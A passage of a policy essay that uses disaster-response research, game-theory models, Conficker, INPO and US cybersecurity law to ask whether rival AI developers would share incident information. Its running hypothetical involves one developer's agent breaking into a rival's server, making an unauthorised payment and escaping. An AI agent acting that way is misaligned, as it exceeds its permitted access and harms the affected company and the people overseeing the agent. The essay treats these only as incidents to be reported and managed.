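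Technology is least able to resolve disagreement. It can put the right people on a call sooner and make it clear that they disagree, as the logs did in Alphen. But at De Ridderhof, the remote teams had to accept that the investigators needed an explosives search. Similarly, a common log could show A and B exactly which files the agent had read, but they would still have to negotiate whether B's staff may inspect the model.

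### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares a shared picture with prior agreement. A fair test would give the same emergency to teams with only a shared picture, only agreed roles and contacts, both, or neither, and then measure the damage. The Belgian experiment has this four-way design, but the researchers assigned the coordinator's job at the start of the session, so the team members had not agreed on anything among themselves. The members also came from services that already worked under the same national emergency rules.

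An earlier experiment by Schraagen and others, which Ganji and colleagues describe, found that teams organised as networks were faster and more accurate than hierarchical teams, and shared more information in difficult scenarios. It compared two ways of organising a team, so it doesn't show how well a shared picture works without a standing network. The field studies don't show this either, because the responders in all of them were trying to use a shared picture inside a standing network. The Rotterdam exercises followed a government response plan, the Alphen responders had fixed levels of command, and Kitsap County used incident command.

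## What studies of prior relationships, liaison and joint protocols found

Research on prior agreement also lacks a clean comparison, because researchers rarely find a large response without any such agreement. "Prior agreement" can mean a written plan, a personal tie between two people, a liaison officer placed in another organisation, or a rehearsal. Companies A and B could have any one of these without the others. They might sign the four-hour rule and never meet, or have no rule but employ two engineers who are old friends. A could station an employee at B, or the companies could hold a yearly drill without a written plan.

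### People who knew each other before the fire

The clearest test of personal ties is *Communication under Fire* (Nowell and Steelman, 2015), which mapped who communicated with whom during three large American wildfires in areas where houses meet wild land. The responders included incident management teams, managers of the local national forest and local agencies. The study looked at familiarity, or how well two responders had known each other before the fire, and at institutional connection, or whether they belonged to the same kind of organisation or did the same kind of job.

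Familiarity and similar roles both shaped who talked to whom, but familiarity seemed to matter more. According to a research brief on the study, Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Communication Under Fire* (2016), responders who already knew each other talked more often and reported fewer problems. Those who also had similar roles reported the fewest. Strangers with similar roles had the most problems, more even than strangers with different roles. The brief suggests that people who do the same job may assume they see a situation the same way, and so explain less than people with different jobs would.

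This result raises a concern about incident command, which relies on standard roles to let strangers from different organisations work together. A shared job title may make people think they understand each other when they don't. For example, the heads of security at A and B might both say "contained" without defining it.

The study measured communication, not how well responders fought the fires. Responders rated their own conversations, and people may be more forgiving of a vague message from a friend than of the same message from a stranger. Some pairs may also have known each other and talked a lot during the fire only because their jobs overlapped.

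In *Exploring communication inefficiencies in disaster response* (2025), Abbas and Miller interviewed 15 senior practitioners, mostly in New Zealand, about why relationships between agencies help. Seven worked in emergency management and eight in health. They said that through good relationships they learned what other agencies could and couldn't do, and sometimes didn't need to consult a formal agreement. One thought agreements worked because of the relationships people formed while going through them. If so, an engineer at developer A would call developer B because she had met someone there, and the agreement would mainly have given them a reason to meet.

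The interviewees said that emergency plans were long and unclear about who did what, went out of date in office folders, and were often no use to people in a hurry. Checks on the plans were also weak. One participant described a ministry official asking local leaders how well they were doing and accepting their answer of eight out of ten. An agency that fell short would get "a naughty letter". Many emergency managers did not use the country's version of incident command because they had no training in it, preferred another system or thought they could manage without one.

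These are the opinions of 15 people, some of whom the researchers found through peer recommendations. People whom colleagues recommend probably have good networks and may overrate their value. One participant blamed much of the trouble in communication on personality clashes, which is a reason for caution about ties, since people who meet at a joint workshop can find that they dislike each other.

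### A derailed train and a thousand responders

Responders can't know everyone in advance. *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster* (Waring, Alison and colleagues, 2018) looked for things that responders who are relative strangers can do during an incident. It studied a nine-hour British exercise with 1,000 practitioners from the emergency services, councils, utilities, the air force and government. The organisers staged a train derailment in which the train had hit a building, several vehicles and some power lines, and had caused a bus to crash into an adult learning centre. Another 175 people played casualties.

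Britain manages such emergencies at three levels. Strategic commanders set the aims, tactical commanders plan how to meet them, and operational commanders run the scene. In the exercise, the strategic and tactical groups worked about five miles from the train. The researchers transcribed their nine meetings, interviewed seven commanders, and had eight observers score the groups on clear communication and on building a shared understanding of the situation. A score of 100 per cent meant that all the observers saw the behaviour consistently throughout.

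| Group and behaviour | 10:00–13:00 | 13:00–16:00 | 16:00–19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: communication | 90% | 75% | 79% |
| Strategic: shared understanding | 86% | 50% | 75% |
| Tactical: communication | 68% | 44% | 100% |
| Tactical: shared understanding | 54% | 63% | 75% |

The strategic group knew of a possible gas leak, but its first meeting overlapped with the tactical group's by 21 minutes, and the news did not reach the tactical commanders. The commanders did not think to invite the gas company, and they sent responders into areas where gas might explode. A company representative warned them at their third meeting, which began more than three hours after the first. A written rule to call in the gas company whenever a train hit a building might have solved this, but a list of contacts would not have, because the commanders did not know they needed the company.

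Giving a reason for a request seemed to help. A transport police officer asked for a list of pupils who had not arrived at school because some of them might be among the casualties, and the council agreed at once to find out. The fire service wanted to know how many people had been on the site so it would know when to stop searching. Once the police understood this, they admitted that they could not give a reliable number, and the fire service accepted that it might have to take the building apart brick by brick.

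The other habit was explaining one's own role or showing an understanding of someone else's. A fire commander, for example, mentioned an existing protocol with the transport police for recovering bodies and evidence while rescuers were still looking for survivors. The two services agreed to work out the details after the meeting. This is one of the few cases in these studies where a joint protocol appears to have saved time.

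By their third meeting, the tactical commanders from the emergency services had also decided to stay together between meetings. Unclear talk and mistaken ideas about the situation made up about 10 per cent of the analysed material from the tactical group's second meeting and 2 per cent from its third. The strategic commanders usually held a short briefing among the emergency services before each full meeting, but they did not hold one before their third, even though a helicopter had just crashed. Unclear talk made up 14 per cent of the material from that meeting, compared with 5 per cent or less in the others.

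The observers' scores fit this account less well. The strategic group got its lowest scores between 13:00 and 16:00, but the muddled third meeting did not start until 16:35. The tactical group's improvement might also be due to practice, or to the incident becoming easier to understand. People gave the most reasons in some of the most confused meetings, perhaps because they explain themselves more when others aren't following. The researchers' argument that explaining helped is plausible, but it rests on what people said in particular exchanges, and the percentages don't prove it.

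The exercise still suggests that some useful behaviour needs little preparation. A's engineer can explain in one sentence why she wants B's logs, even to somebody she has never met. But the commanders said that earlier training and work together had helped them, and the exercise had no comparison group of commanders without that experience.

### The liaison officer's job

Commanders can stay together fairly easily when they are all in one building for the day. When organisations work apart, a liaison officer can provide some of the same benefit.

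For *Spanning boundaries to support effective multi-agency coordination in emergency management*, Curnin (2015) interviewed and held focus groups with liaison officers from public and private organisations in three Australian states, and followed some of them at work during catastrophic bushfires. He drew on earlier research that describes four activities of people who work across the boundary between organisations. They represent their home organisation (ambassador), fit its work together with that of others (coordinator), look for information (scout) and control what information leaves (guard).

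A liaison officer acting as a scout needs access to the people who know what is happening. An ambassador needs the authority to make promises that the home organisation will keep, and a coordinator needs to know both sides well enough to see when their plans conflict. A guard needs clear instructions about what to withhold. Guarding would probably be the hardest part of the job for a liaison officer at a rival, because A's officer at B might have to ask about a break-in and protect A's secrets in the same conversation.

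Curnin considers liaison officers fundamental to coordination between agencies, but says they face many social, organisational and technical difficulties. His thesis also examines "swift trust", which members of a temporary group place in one another before they have had time to earn it. He did not compare emergencies with and without liaison officers, and liaison officers are likely to think their own job is important.

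Waring and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that a liaison officer's authority matters. In the British exercise, the fire service's tactical commander stayed at the scene and a liaison officer represented the service at the command centre. One of the other commanders had expected an adviser and said it helped "an awful lot" to have someone of equal rank in the group. A liaison officer who needs approval from their own organisation before agreeing to anything adds little that a phone call couldn't provide.

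### A compact between states

The wildfire and liaison studies provide little evidence on whether a written agreement can work between people who don't know each other. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, under which American states lend one another people and equipment, is a better test. South-eastern states began it in 1993, Congress ratified it in 1996, and every state now belongs.

*Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergency and Disaster Management* (Kapucu and Garayev, 2011) describes how member states request and send help. After a governor declares an emergency, a small team from other member states travels to the affected state and helps assess its needs. The team sends out requests, and states that can help reply with what they have and what it would cost. The two states negotiate and sign an agreement, the help arrives, and the requesting state then reimburses the other.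 States can decline to send help, and none has authority over another.

Hurricanes Katrina and Rita severely tested the compact in 2005. Kapucu and Garayev concluded that it worked fairly well. Its people identified urgent needs quickly and matched helpers to them, even though the negotiating officials kept changing and had little trust in one another. This is probably the best evidence for a written agreement. Because the states had already agreed how to request help and that the state receiving it would pay, they could cooperate without first building relationships.

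But many professionals had never heard of the compact. Some people covering for the official contacts outside office hours did not know how to handle a request, and states that had offered help often could not tell whether anyone still wanted it. Resources were slow to arrive. A and B would have a similar problem if the person covering B's emergency number at the weekend had never heard of the four-hour rule.

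The study relied mainly on the compact's own after-action report, so the organisation was largely evaluating itself. The study also does not show how fast help would have come without the compact. Most of the emergency managers involved wanted to use the compact again, which suggests they found it useful, but they too may have had nothing to compare it with.

### Manchester, 22 May 2017

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked people leaving a concert at Manchester Arena, killing 22 and physically injuring 237 others. The emergency services already had much of what advocates of prior agreement recommend, including manuals and training courses for the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). According to IFSEC Global, JESIP was a response to recommendations from the inquest into the London bombings of July 2005. The principles call on commanders from different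 services to meet in one place or, failing that, to communicate well, and to share what they know and assess the risks together.

Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, said JESIP "almost completely failed" on the night, according to Professional Security. The table shows what happened to the main steps of a joint response, based on the inquiry's chronology and press reports of its hearings.

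| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meet in one place | The transport police, ambulance service and fire service each chose a different meeting point |
| Open a shared channel | Police control staff checked who was listening on the proposed joint radio channel at 23:58 |
| Pass on warnings | Greater Manchester Police told the fire service at 00:15 that it was treating the attack as a possible gun attack, and the ambulance service's tactical commander at 00:18 |
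| Assess the risk together | Nobody asked the police commander at the scene whether it was safe for other rescuers |
| Declare a major incident | The transport police and ambulance service did so within half an hour, and Greater Manchester Police at 00:57 |
| Settle who leads | The two police forces agreed on this at 01:16 |

The services failed to meet almost from the beginning. This Is Lancashire reported that, more than ten minutes after the explosion, a transport police constable chose a car park near the Arena as a meeting point. The ambulance service picked another place nearby, and the fire service later chose one about three miles away. The transport police gave up on the car park nearly half an hour later because nobody had come.

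The first fire engine reached the scene at 00:36, more than two hours after the explosion. The last living casualty had left the City Room, the foyer where the bomb went off, almost an hour earlier. Firefighters had suitable stretchers and training for this kind of rescue. In their absence, police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Only three paramedics went into the room to treat people. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better. It found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved, and concluded that the others could not have been.

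The most serious gap in communication concerned Operation Plato, the national plan for an attack by roaming gunmen. Inspector Dale Sexton, the duty officer at Greater Manchester Police headquarters, declared it after reports of gunshot injuries and a gunman. According to the inquiry's chronology, the police did not tell the fire service about the declaration until 00:15. In that minute, the fire officer in charge asked his control room whether anyone had declared Operation Plato, and staff there said no. This chronology does not fit the explanation in Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021), which said that the fire service kept its crews away because of the declaration, as national guidance required.

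The fire commanders needed the opinion of people who could see the room. Armed police had quickly established that there were no gunmen in it. The police commander there, firearms officers and the only paramedic present in the first 44 minutes all thought it safe enough for rescuers without special protection. The inquiry found that nobody had asked for the police officers' views. The people best placed to judge the risk already agreed, so the services did not have to negotiate over how much to accept, but the commanders deciding whether to send help did not know they agreed.

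Sexton told the inquiry that he deliberately did not inform the other services about Operation Plato because he feared they would not send key responders into the room. Saunders found a different reason, that Sexton "simply had too much to do", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. Within 26 minutes of the explosion, Sexton was hard to reach by phone. The Independent reported that the transport police had to call the emergency number and wait in the same queue as the public.

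Each explanation points to a different weakness in the agreement. If Sexton was overloaded, the plan gave too much work to one person, and the remedy is more staff or a separate line. If he kept quiet on purpose, he did so because the agreement required rescuers to withdraw after a warning, and he thought people would die as a result. The remedy in that case would have been to change the agreement so that a warning did not automatically withdraw the rescuers, rather than to add staff.

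The first weakness had appeared a year earlier, in May 2016, when the services rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping centre in an exercise called Winchester Accord. The duty officer was overwhelmed then too. Greater Manchester Police has since admitted that it did not act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

The fire service learned about Operation Plato through a liaison officer, after failing to learn about it any other way. At 23:44, the police asked the fire service to send one to their headquarters. He arrived at 00:05, learned about the operation at 00:15 and told a senior colleague at 00:18, 13 minutes after arriving.

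But the ambulance service's tactical commander, Annemarie Rooney, had been in the same police control room since 23:12. Within three minutes, the police told her that the attacker was a suicide bomber and that there had been no shooting. Nobody told her about Operation Plato for another hour, and she did not tell her commander at the scene until 00:54. Besides a place in the control room, a liaison officer needs access to whoever has the information, and someone must be responsible for passing it on.

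The inquiry's wider explanation is that the plans broke down at every stage. Some staff had never learned them, and others found them unclear, misunderstood them or did not carry them out. Senior commanders generally said it was not their job to check what their subordinates had done, and in at least two services one person's omission could delay the response. Most responders from the other services did not notice that the fire service was missing. Saunders thought they would have noticed if the joint principles had become second nature.

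At one point he suggested scrapping JESIP. The witnesses all thought its principles were still the best way to get help to the injured, so he kept it and recommended more training and "the right sort of practice". A sceptic could object, as after Hurricane Katrina, that supporters are blaming the people rather than the system. The supporters have a better answer than usual in the Manchester case, because the chronology shows which conversations did not take place and who could have supplied the missing facts. However, the chronology does not show that more training would have made those conversations happen.

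### Which kind of agreement has the best support

In *Multiplexity in Conceptualizing Network Effectiveness in Emergency Management*, Hu, Sadiq and Kapucu (2022) argue that researchers should distinguish the different kinds of relationship between organisations when they judge how well a network performs. This distinction matters considerably for the four kinds of prior agreement.

Personal ties have the best research support. The wildfire study is the only one here that compares people who had a tie with people who did not, and it also separates the tie from shared roles. Its result concerns the quality of communication, though, and ties have practical limits. In Manchester, knowing Sexton well would not have helped the transport police inspector get through, because Sexton's phone was busy. Ties also depend on particular people, who go off shift and eventually change jobs.

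Placing a liaison officer in the control room is a good way to get information through when the phone is busy. The fire officer's 13 minutes are the most direct evidence in these studies of a particular arrangement getting a vital fact to the people who needed it. But that evidence comes from one officer on one night, and Rooney's experience in the same control room was mixed. The evidence for liaison officers is therefore weaker than the evidence for ties, though liaison officers may be more useful in some emergencies.

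Rehearsal is harder to rank because exercises are one of the main ways people from different agencies meet, so a study that finds a benefit from familiarity may partly be measuring the benefit of exercises. Exercises are also good at revealing faults, but someone then has to fix them. In New Zealand, one of Abbas and Miller's participants said responders "absolutely hate" exercises and often saw them as volunteers pushing paper round a table. An exercise like that might not build useful relationships or reveal useful faults.

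Written plans have the weakest support when used on their own. Manchester had several, and many of the people who were supposed to use them did not know what was in them. The interstate compact is the main exception, but its task was unusually well suited to a written agreement. A state that wants to borrow a rescue team has some time for paperwork, and it mostly needs to know what the other state has and what it costs. A plan can also give someone formal authority, which friendship can't. The two police forces in Manchester took two and three-quarter hours to agree who was in charge, and Saunders recommended that forces that share a site settle this beforehand.

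### Better ties or better agencies

Agencies with strong ties may respond well for reasons other than those ties. Abbas and Miller's interviewees named tight budgets as a reason for having too few joint exercises. A well-funded agency can pay for the exercises that build ties and also for newer radios, more staff and better training. Good management may also lead an agency both to keep up its contacts and to maintain its equipment.

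The wildfire study is less open to this objection than most because it looks at familiarity between pairs of responders. A wealthy agency's staff will know some of the people at a fire and not others, so its wealth can't easily explain why conversations went better between people who knew each other. Other differences between the pairs might explain it. Sociable people probably know more of their colleagues and may also communicate more clearly, and experienced people have had more time to meet others and to learn the job.

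A different version of the objection applies to the compact, because states chose whether to offer help. Those that took part in 2005 were probably the ones with resources to spare and officials who wanted to cooperate, so their success is weaker evidence of how a compact would work among reluctant members.

Researchers could address much of this by randomly choosing which pairs of agencies get a liaison officer or a series of joint exercises, then measuring how long an important fact takes to pass between them. None of the studies here did so. Comparing the same agencies before and after a change would be a weaker test, and Manchester might allow such a comparison.

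Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* says that the service has carried out recommendations from a review that the mayor set up after the attack, and has tested the changes in many major incidents. It also says that the service is now better equipped, trained and exercised. So even if information now passes faster between the police and the fire service, it will be difficult to tell which of these changes caused the improvement.

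## Whether competitors share information when it can hurt them

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from organisations with a public duty to help. Frontier developers may lose customers, lawsuits or a technical lead by sharing information, so they may not behave like the organisations in the wildfire and Manchester studies, even if those studies are correct.

### Public agencies have interests too

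Public agencies also protect themselves, so they differ less from competing companies than it seems. Van Santen (2009), in *Crisis Decision Making through a Negotiation Mental Model*, describes the teams that manage a crisis from above the front line as groups with no single commander. Their members all want to end the crisis, but that goal is often abstract, and their separate interests can bring them into conflict.

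Kalkman, Kerstholt and Roelofs (2018), in *Crisis response team decision-making as a bureau-political process*, used an experiment with eight crisis response teams to study how liaison officers with different views and interests reach joint decisions. Sometimes an officer claimed the right to make a decision and made it alone. If the others rejected the claim, or nobody made one, the team negotiated until it agreed. These negotiations mostly began because the officers saw the situation differently. Clashing interests also mattered, but less.

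This answers the objection only in part. A phone call or a shared picture can often help officers who see a fire differently settle the matter by comparing facts. A and B could compare every fact and still want opposite things, because B most wants to know what A would most like to hide. A badly run police force may face a public inquiry, but it has no competitor that could take its place.

### A small model of the decision

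To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose an incident leaves one company, the holder, with facts that its rival needs. If the holder shares them, it loses c = $4 million and the rival gains b = $10 million.

Once the incident has happened, the company holding the information knows that it is the one holding it. Sharing would leave it 4 worse off and bring it no benefit, so it doesn't share, even though the two companies together would be 6 better off if it did.

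Before any incident, neither company knows which of them will be the holder. If the odds are equal, each can expect this from an agreement to share:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3

With equal odds, both would sign. But if A runs far more agents than B and expects to be the holder in 80 per cent of incidents, its expected payoff becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, and it refuses. With these payoffs, a company refuses if it expects to be the holder more than about 71 per cent of the time. They could still reach an agreement if B offered A something else in return, or if they signed early, before it becomes clear whose agents cause most of the trouble.

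Signing is the easy part. On the night of an incident the holder again faces a loss of 4, and it may be tempted to break its promise. It has a reason to keep it if the two companies will go on dealing with each other and its silence would end the arrangement for good. Sharing then lasts if

p(b − c) × d/(1 − d) ≥ c

The left-hand side is the value of future sharing, and the right-hand side is the cost of sharing today. The symbol p is the chance, in any one quarter, that A holds facts B needs, and B has the same chance of holding facts A needs. In an average quarter A therefore gains pb and loses pc, for a net gain of p(b − c). The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value a company places on a dollar next quarter compared with a dollar now. It is lower if the company is impatient or expects the two to stop dealing with each other soon. Each future quarter counts for d times the one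 before, so together they count for d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d), or 9 when d is 0.9.

| Case | p | c | d | Value of future sharing | Does sharing last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents are common | 0.3 | 4 | 0.9 | 16.2 | Yes |
| Incidents are rare | 0.03 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.62 | No |
| Incidents are rare, but sharing costs half as much | 0.03 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.16 | Yes, just |
| Incidents are common, but the companies care little about the future | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | No |

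Each company holds something the other needs about once every ten months when p is 0.3, and about once every eight years when p is 0.03.

Two fire services lose almost nothing by sharing information, so they will probably share it during an emergency even without an agreement. Competitors probably won't, so agreeing in advance may be their only way to get the benefit. Rivalry therefore makes early agreement more valuable, but it also makes compliance less certain, especially for rare events, because a company that shares may wait years for others to reciprocate. Frontier developers have signed a voluntary sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, as the model would predict, but a developer will find it harder to comply when it has something embarrassing to report.

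The formula also assumes that B finds out when A has kept quiet. In the invented case, B blames a thief and may never learn otherwise. Even when incidents are common, A will share only if it thinks B has at least about a one-in-four chance of discovering its silence (4 divided by 16.2). Outside inspectors could raise that chance. A legal penalty for silence, which an AI reporting law might impose, would also help if the authorities could detect violations.

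A and B could also tie rare disclosures to common ones. If they swap minor warnings every week and both find this useful, a company that hides a serious incident also risks losing the weekly exchange. This is a reason to prefer an arrangement in regular use over one reserved for disasters.

### Why close competitors might share more

Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary security breaches. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that sell similar products. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and how much of what it knows about its own breaches to share with an information-sharing alliance, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Both firms then set their prices.

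In the model, disclosure can hurt the firm that shares, because the alliance may leak. If a firm's breaches become public, it loses loyal customers as well as those who shop around. But customers also feel safer buying from a firm when they know its rival is passing on what it has learned. The model assumes that the first small disclosures do little damage and that full disclosure does a lot, so firms share some of their information but never all of it.

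Surprisingly, firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. If firm A's disclosures make firm B's product more attractive, B can raise its price, which lets A raise its own. Close competitors benefit most from this weaker price competition. Customers pay more for products they trust more, and society as a whole is still better off than with no sharing.

All this holds only if A's disclosures help B's sales. If they hurt B's sales instead, neither firm shares anything in the model. Frontier developers could easily be in that position, since news that A's agent escaped may make a bank nervous about buying B's agents too. Firms also have less reason to share if doing so lowers the rival's cost of serving each extra customer, because the rival can then cut its prices.

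Even when sharing is profitable, the firms do too little of it. Each ignores the benefit to its rival, and an alliance that maximises its members' joint profits still ignores some of the benefit to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage coordination on security while preventing coordination on prices. They also find that a firm that commits first will promise to share more, because it knows the next firm will respond by sharing more too, and both then earn higher profits. A large AI developer might therefore benefit from publishing its own sharing rule without waiting for its rivals.

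The paper does not test its results on real firms. Its model has two firms that are alike, whereas frontier developers differ. The paper mentions preliminary work suggesting that the firm best able to use shared information may have less incentive to share its own, which would be a problem if that firm were also the technical leader. The model also assumes that firms share as much as they have chosen to, although Gal-Or and Ghose warn that a member could join an alliance and then renege.

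### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Companies might also share because an AI catastrophe would hurt all of them. The climate experiments that Mengesha uses suggest that this shared risk may not be enough, because cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all.

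Another invented example shows why uncertainty is so damaging to cooperation. Ten companies can each spend 1 on precautions, and a disaster would cost each of them 15. If they know that preventing it takes all ten payments, a company that holds back saves 1 and loses 15, so each pays as long as it expects the others to. Now suppose the number of payments needed could be anything from one to twenty, with equal chances. Each payment then lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which saves the company making it 0.75 on average. Since a payment costs 1, no company pays, even though each payment would save the ten companies an average of 7.5 in total.

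Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* does not support the claim about consequences, since players still cooperated when they were unsure how much damage crossing the threshold would do. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, who could disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still cooperate. They would have more trouble cooperating if they had no idea how close the catastrophe was.

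Cooperation does not require complete certainty about the threshold either. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) found strong support for the prediction that groups would succeed when this uncertainty was small and fail once it passed a certain size. Better measurement of dangerous capabilities could therefore help companies cooperate even if it never shows exactly where the danger begins.

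The comparison is loose, because paying into a fund is different from admitting a mistake. But it suggests that fear of a common catastrophe will not be enough to make A's engineer place an awkward call, since nobody can tell her whether this incident is the one that matters. A trigger helps because she then knows exactly when she has to call, even though nobody knows where disaster begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* adds that cooperation in such games is especially likely when players can talk and see what others do. Joint drills would give companies a chance to do both.

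### The companies that fought Conficker

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread among Windows computers, eventually infecting millions. Every day, infected machines checked 250 random-looking web addresses for instructions. Anyone who owned one of those addresses could try to send the machines new orders. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, and early in 2009 a group of companies and volunteers set out to register or block them before the worm's author could use them. The group then had less than three weeks to prepare for a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains.

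The Conficker Working Group's 30 listed members included competing antivirus firms, such as Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, and competing companies that run internet domains. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 members. It describes how the members dealt with several obstacles that rival AI companies would also face.

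| Obstacle | What the group did | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees, and most registrars did not charge | Some national domain operators resented the staff time, and some said they would stop blocking one version of the worm |
| Fear that others would exploit pooled data | Georgia Tech, a university, held the data under agreements about access and use | Many members thought researchers made too little use of the data |
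| Fear that a rival would dominate | The leading members decided by consensus | Nobody could assign a task and insist on it |
| Competition for credit | The members made a joint announcement | Some talked to the press separately, and others resented it |

These companies risked fairly little by sharing. The information they exchanged was about a criminal's program, so it did not reveal misconduct of their own. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software, but Microsoft had already released a patch. Sharing also helped them every day, because there were always new addresses to block. Members expected to meet again, and one said that 80 to 90 per cent of the people involved would appear on lists for other joint efforts. Besides wanting to stop the worm, some organisations may have wanted publicity, a market for their research, or not to be left out.

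No formal rule kept anyone in the group. One member said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do" because people would have quit. This made it hard to hold members accountable for mistakes. In March 2009 the group failed to register a few of the addresses, and more machines upgraded to the new version.

Nearly all the interviewees thought the group had kept the worm's author from using the infected machines for a major attack. They were less satisfied with the other results, because at least five million computers still carried the worm and nobody had caught its author. These judgements come largely from the group's own members, who also reviewed a draft of the study. No one knows what the worm's author would have done without the group.

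The Conficker group grew out of a set of lasting relationships and soon built a common record of infections, though it was not a standing network. Its members did not want a permanent organisation to manage all such threats, because they expected each one to be different. Most preferred small groups that form when needed, with contacts and tools already in place. Their preference supports agreeing on a process before an incident and leaving much of the content of the response open. The case is weaker evidence on whether a developer would report its own agent, because the group was fighting an outsider.

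### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators had to report their own faults. After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and it circulates lessons from mishaps. It keeps the plant evaluations confidential.

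Sharing was in the operators' interest because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Even a well-run utility had good reason to care about the worst-run reactor in the country. INPO rates plants, and a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face the others. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO cannot shut a plant down, but a federal regulator can. In the model's terms, the inspections make silence easier to detect, and the ratings and premiums increase the penalty for poor conduct.

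American plants became much more reliable over the following decades. But the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

The operators also competed with each other less than AI companies do. Around 1980, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility that admitted a fault did not usually lose customers to a neighboring one, whereas A and B sell to the same customers. A and B do share the risk that a disaster at one company would bring harsh rules for everyone, and inspectors could check whether A had reported what its logs contained. But B's employees could not easily join A's inspection team without seeing things A would want to hide, so the inspectors would probably have to come from outside the industry. Mengesha adds that older safety regimes built trust over decades of practice, and he thinks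 AI developers need a regime in place before the kind of disaster that usually prompts one.

### The sector centres

The Information Sharing and Analysis Centers are closer to what frontier developers might set up, since their members often compete directly. A US presidential directive encouraged industries to create them and left the design largely to the companies. Nineteen large technology companies announced one for their industry in January 2001. Members report threats and breaches to the centre, which sends all members a combined view of them and advice on good practice.

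A member of an information-sharing centre is supposed to gain by learning about many other companies' problems in exchange for revealing its own. It gains even more if it takes the information and reveals nothing, and Gal-Or and Ghose thought the centres lacked good incentives to prevent this. As of 2005, some sectors had no fully working centre, and participation in the others was mixed. The chemical industry's network had at least set standards for authenticating and verifying what members shared.

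Leaks also deterred companies from sharing. In January 2003 the security company NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing on information about flaws that NGSS had reported in confidence. NGSS feared that its competitors might have received the information, and it stopped working with CERT. Company A would have similar worries about a common log, especially if B's staff could search it.

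The centres' early record is the least encouraging of the three cases. In the other two, members had a worm to block every day or colleagues inspecting their plants. The centres' members had neither, and many could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to share. This evidence is two decades old, and the United States has since changed its laws to try to make sharing less risky.

### What American law protects

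In 2015, Congress tried to reduce the legal risks of sharing, without requiring anyone to share. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* says the law covers sharing with the government and among companies. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists its main protections, including limits on liability related to sharing, an exemption from public-records requests, and safeguards for legal privilege. Doc McConnell, a policy specialist quoted in Alger's (2026) *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, adds an exemption from antitrust law and a ban on using the data for regulatory enforcement.

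These protections have been unreliable lately. They expired on 30 September 2025. Companies could still share information, but new exchanges would no longer have the Act's protection, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. In November, Congress extended the law to 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. President Trump signed the next renewal on 3 February, a few days after that extension ended, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* says the renewal applied retroactively. A further stopgap runs only until 11 December 2026.

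The lapses offer a rough test of whether legal protection matters. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing entirely in 2025 until they knew the protections were back. Cybersecurity Dive reported that businesses that had stopped might be unwilling to resume with another expiry date so close. These accounts fit the model, in which companies can stop sharing if it was only just worthwhile and its downsides grow. However, they don't measure how much companies shared, and many of the people who give such accounts want Congress to renew the law.

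At the start of December the law still had no long-term renewal, and 35 industry groups were pressing for one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They hoped to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

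Even a permanent law would help A only partly. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The network address and password that A's agent used would probably count, but details of an agent that made an unauthorised payment might not. The liability protection also covers only the sharing itself. It may stop B from suing A over the phone call, but it does not protect A from liability for what its agent did to B's server, which could be the largest part of A's costs.

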